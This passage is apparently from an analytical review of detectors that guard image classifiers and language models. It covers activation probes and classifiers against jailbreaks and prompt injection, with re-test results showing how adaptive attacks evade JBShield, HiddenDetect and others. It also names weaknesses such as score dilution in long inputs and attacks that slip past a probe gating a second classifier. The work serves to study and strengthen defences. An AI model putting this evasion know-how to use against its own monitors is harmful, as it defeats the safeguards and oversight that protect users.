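The detector did better as the attacks took more steps, although extra steps in a good search should make attacks harder to detect. The fixed weights are a likely explanation, because the attack may have kept making the classifier more confident in the wrong label long after the label had changed, at the expense of evading the detector. Repeating the test with selective or orthogonal steps would be an easy way to check. Vashagh and Razavi-Far say that future work should try stronger adaptive attacks.

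The figures for both detectors come from their designers. Given how earlier defences have fared when re-tested, the modest result in *Learning to Verify* is easier to believe, because the attack used to test it clearly worked much of the time.

### How far the record can be trusted

All thirteen defences failed, but thirteen is a small sample. If one published defence in ten were robust, a random draw of thirteen would still contain no robust ones with probability $0.9^{13}$, or about 25%. Even if one in five were robust, the probability would be 5.5%.

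The sample wasn't random either. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences for variety, and they may have been drawn to those that looked breakable. They say, however, that they reported every defence they initially selected, including one they expected to hold up. Athalye and colleagues' earlier study avoided this problem by covering every eligible paper from one conference, and the two methods based on adversarial training held up.

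Carlini's tally is harder to interpret because it counts only the defences he broke and leaves out any he attacked without success. Failed attacks make less interesting papers, so they are probably published less often than successful ones. The tally can also miss weak defences. Researchers have proposed hundreds, and if as few people re-test them as Carlini says, many weak ones must remain unbroken because nobody has attacked them.

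So the record can't be used to estimate what share of defences are robust. It is much better evidence that designers' own evaluations are unreliable. These evaluations, including adaptive ones, have repeatedly overstated robustness by a wide margin, so a new defence tested only by its designers deserves little confidence until someone else has attacked it.

The word "broken" also covers very different outcomes. Of the thirteen defences Tramèr and colleagues re-tested, eight ended with accuracy of 5% or less on CIFAR-10. Two more were fooled by changes about as small as those that fool undefended systems. Mixup Inference added almost no robustness to the adversarially trained network underneath it. Yin and colleagues' detectors and ME-Net lost much of their claimed robustness but kept some. When Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's preprocessing and attacked the bare network, they couldn't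 get its accuracy below 10% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, where an ordinary network scores zero. Training on damaged and rebuilt images had apparently made the network slightly robust, but they couldn't explain why.

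## Detectors that read the activations of language models

Reading a network's hidden layers has become popular again, this time to protect language models. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, but some prompts, known as jailbreaks, get a model to answer anyway. A detector that reads the model's activations is meant to catch these prompts, or harmful requests in general, before an answer reaches the user.

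A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for every token at every layer. The simplest detector is a linear probe, which computes

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

where $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The developer reads $p_t$ as the probability that the text is harmful. Other detectors measure how far the activations lie from those of ordinary prompts, often with the Mahalanobis distance that Lee and colleagues used on images.

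A probe adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

### What changes with text

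Gradients guide attacks on text much less accurately than attacks on images, because an attacker can brighten a pixel by 1/255 but can't change a word by a small fraction. She has to replace the word, add more words or start again. Text also has no agreed perturbation budget, since a jailbreak doesn't have to resemble any original text in the way that an altered picture of a panda must still look like a panda.

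Someone attacking a language model needs more than a wrong label. An image attacker who copies the representation of a gibbon gets the label "gibbon", which is all she wanted. But if a prompt's activations matched those of a request for a cake recipe at every token, the model would reply with a cake recipe. The attacker needs activations that look harmless to the detector but still lead to a harmful answer. These aims might conflict, which is a reason to hope for more from detectors on language models than on images. But a detector that reduces thousands of activations to a few scores leaves the attacker a lot of freedom. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Bailey and colleagues that attackers can get past leading monitors of this kind and still obtain harmful answers.

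Tramèr's theorem, which turns a robust detector into a slow classifier robust to changes half as large, does not apply directly to jailbreak detectors. Researchers can count the words that differ between two texts, but attackers don't have to keep that number small, and a single word can make a harmless request harmful. The proof also requires the detector to accept the unaltered original, but a jailbreak usually starts from a harmful request, which a detector of harmful requests should already reject. Researchers therefore can't check a claim about a jailbreak detector by comparing it with the best known classifier for changes half as large, so re-testing matters even more.

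### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield scores how closely a prompt's activations resemble those of harmful requests and, separately, those of known jailbreaks. It flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its accuracy ranged from 77% to 100% across nine ordinary attacks on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. Its designers also tried an adaptive attack on that model and reported a 0% success rate for the attack.

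Derya and Sunar repeated the adaptive test on the same model, with an attacker who had full access to the model and the detector. The strongest version of their attack produced 88 prompts from 100 harmful requests. JBShield flagged none of them, and an automated judge rated the model's answers to 47 of them, or 53.4%, as harmful. The success rate averaged 46.2% across five versions of the attack. It never exceeded 6.1% for an attack that ignored the detector, so a static test would have supported the original claim.

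Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 example prompts of each kind did not help, and attack success stayed between 43.6% and 64.1%. JBShield's second component changes the activations of suspicious prompts to steer the model towards refusing. With it in use, the strongest attack still succeeded 30.7% of the time.

Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It takes readings at three layers for each of the last five tokens in a prompt. Each reading measures how closely the activations line up with the "refusal direction", the direction that separates harmful requests, which the model normally refuses, from harmless ones. From these 15 readings RTV computes two Mahalanobis distances, $d_+$ to typical harmless prompts and $d_-$ to typical harmful ones, and flags the prompt if

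$$M(x) = \min\big(d_+(x),\, d_-(x)\big)$$

is above a threshold. A plain harmful request therefore passes, and the developer relies on the model to refuse it. RTV looks for prompts that resemble neither group.

At a false positive rate of 5%, RTV caught all 164 test prompts taken from the attacks on JBShield. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 81% of them. This was a static test, since the prompts had been designed against another detector. Derya and Sunar also ran two adaptive attacks on RTV. The better one succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

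RTV's designers say the figure is low because stopping the model from refusing conflicts with keeping the readings typical of harmless prompts. This is doubtful, because the model doesn't refuse harmless prompts, so the two aims should often agree. Most runs also ended at a fixed limit of 600 steps, and an attacker who ran more steps might do better. Attackers might not even need to adapt to RTV, since it caught only 58% of prompts from an existing attack that produces fluent text. All the results for RTV come from its own designers, who tested it on one model.

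### HiddenDetect and its replacement

HiddenDetect compares a prompt's activations at several layers with a direction associated with refusals, and flags the prompt if they are too similar. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested it alongside three other detectors and one of their own in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). They set each threshold to reject 5% of a sample of harmless prompts, then attacked each detector with full knowledge of it. The table shows the share of attack prompts detected, with the false positive rate from the same test in brackets. Llama 2 and Vicuna are open models with 7 billion parameters.

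| Detector | Ordinary attack, Llama 2 | Adaptive attack, Llama 2 | Adaptive attack, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% (5%) | 4% (9%) | 0% (5%) |
| SaP | 73% (4%) | 0% (6%) | 0% (8%) |
| HSF | 38% (5%) | 28% (4%) | 0% (7%) |
| GradSafe | 71% (4%) | 12% (3%) | 0% (4%) |
| MTK (Zhang and colleagues' own) | 95% (5%) | 76% (5%) | 85% (4%) |

On Llama 2, HiddenDetect flagged harmless prompts about twice as often as attacks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 78% of attempts on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna evaded HiddenDetect and also got a harmful answer. Like HiddenDetect, SaP and HSF read hidden layers, while GradSafe reads gradients.

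MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics) compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer, it ranks the references by how close their activations are to the prompt's, and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. A harmless prompt should stay close to other harmless prompts throughout the network. A jailbreak tends to move between the two groups from layer to layer, and MTK flags unusual sequences of ranks.

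In 27 adaptive tests on Llama 2, MTK's detection rate ranged from 29% to 100%. It was lowest where the attack rarely worked, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that at most 19% of attempts both jailbroke the model and evaded MTK. They multiplied the attack's success rate by the share of prompts that MTK missed, which assumes that successful jailbreaks are as easy to detect as failed ones.

A more serious doubt is that the attack on MTK may have been weak. A ranking has no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues had to attack an approximation of their detector. Thermometer encoding also looked robust until Athalye and colleagues found a good enough approximation. MTK may be harder to evade than the other four, but its designers ran all these tests, and they compared a good attack on HiddenDetect with an attack of unknown quality on MTK.

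MTK also had a lower false positive rate (2%) than HiddenDetect (6%) and HSF (32%) on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one about baking a bomb-shaped cake. A detector calibrated only on everyday prompts can have a much higher false positive rate for people who work in security or medicine.

### Twelve defences and a report from Google

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, and others target prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that a model reading it will act against its user.

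The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. Three defences add protective instructions to the prompt, and attacks on them succeeded at least 95% of the time. Three others train the model on known attacks, and attacks on them succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Four are separate filters that read text, and the most resistant let 71% of attacks through. The last two rely on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know. One let 76% of attacks through when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% when she did, and the other failed in every case.

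None of the twelve defences was a detector that reads activations. The closest was Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal representations of harmful content, and attacks on it succeeded every time. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about activation detectors, but it is relevant to how they should be tested. In an online competition with more than 500 participants, people got past every defence they were given, while an automated search succeeded on 69% of a selected subset. With images, simple gradient attacks usually beat anything a person could devise by hand. If automated attacks on text are weaker than human ones, RTV and MTK have not been tested against the most effective kind of attacker, because their designers used only automated searches.

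*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google tested eight defences for its own model, Gemini 2.0. Google tried three attacks on each defence, first unadapted and then adapted to that defence. The adapted attack did at least as well in 16 of the 24 cases. It did worse in the other eight, even though an adaptive attacker can always use the unadapted attack instead. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences made successful attacks harder to find without making the model safer, which resembles gradient masking. Developers therefore need to test a defence against both versions of an attack and judge it by the one that does better.

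Most of these defences worked on text. One filter flagged text to which a language model assigned a low probability. When its threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, even without being adapted to the filter. Google also trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks, and Shi and colleagues report that such training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably reducing its other abilities. They don't think it is enough on its own, and recommend protection at every level, from the model to the applications and hardware around it.

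### Activation classifiers in deployment

In January 2026, two developers reported on probes built for everyday use. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads all layers of the model as the model writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, a small language model, also scores the exchange. The system then blocks or allows the answer according to a weighted average of the two scores.

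This system ran for a month in a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Almost all users are legitimate, so 0.05% is roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate, far below the 5% common in academic tests. At that rate, the system would still flag 500 queries in every million.

Outside testers then tried to break it for rewards in a programme run with the security company HackerOne, looking for jailbreaks that would work on eight test questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

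| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and easy to believe, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the rate found for two classifiers in sequence, testers would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is no real evidence of improvement. The test questions, the rewards and the protected model also changed between systems.

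No tester in the programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the version with the probe, in an estimated 1,736 hours of work. Testers in the programme had also found none against two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The UK and US government AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI also tested various versions, but the counts in the table come from the reward programme. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe by itself only on a static set of about 7,000 recorded exchanges.

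*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings shaped the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini for its users. The main difficulty was long inputs, where a probe that averages its scores over the whole text can miss a short harmful passage. If 100 harmful tokens score 4 each and 9,900 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is −0.95, and the probe does not flag the text. One such probe missed 99% of attacks in long inputs.

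The probe that Kramár and colleagues prefer takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of the inputs it should have flagged and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless long inputs. Relying on the highest score can easily cause false alarms, and another design that did so wrongly flagged 82% of the same harmless inputs.

Overall, the preferred probe made slightly more errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash did on the same prompts (2.6% against 2.0%, in an average that gives most weight to false alarms), at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it missed 42% of a set of prompts intended to test it against determined attackers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues call this set adaptive, but they produced it without feedback from the probe, so it was static by the usual definition. They acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce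 the success of adaptive attacks.

### What a breakable detector is worth

A developer might reasonably use a detector that a determined attacker can beat. A probe takes so little compute that it is worth running even if it only stops careless or unskilled users, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for this.

It is less clear whether probes make attacks take much more effort. A slower attack doesn't make the model itself more robust, but delay helps the defender of a live service, who can suspend accounts that keep triggering the detector. The one high-risk vulnerability in the version with the probe took 30 hours to find. Against the previous generation, testers needed 27 hours on average to find a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. These figures measure different things, and neither amount of time is a large obstacle to a well-funded group. Someone who finds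 a jailbreak can also share it, and others can then skip the search and use it until the developer blocks it.

Evading a detector can also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of a kind that had got past their previous system and measured how well Claude Opus 4 then answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. Attackers don't have this problem in image classification, where a wrong label is equally useful however they obtained it. The gap between the two attacks suggests that better attacks could reduce accuracy less.

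The re-tests of JBShield and HiddenDetect also gave the attacker the model's parameters. This is a realistic test for a detector that protects an open model, because anyone can download the model. Users of Claude or Gemini can only send prompts and read the replies, which makes searching for an attack much harder. Even so, people in Nasr and colleagues' competition succeeded with limited feedback.

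A probe used alongside other detectors helps most if it makes different mistakes from them. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier caught more attacks than either did alone. However, these results come from recorded attacks. An adaptive attacker looks for prompts that get past every detector, and Nasr and colleagues still succeeded against several filters at once.

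The order of the layers also matters. When a probe selects which exchanges go to the second classifier, an attack that scores low enough on the probe never reaches that classifier. Lowering the probe's threshold reduces this risk but sends more exchanges to the second classifier, which takes more compute than the probe, so the system saves less compute.
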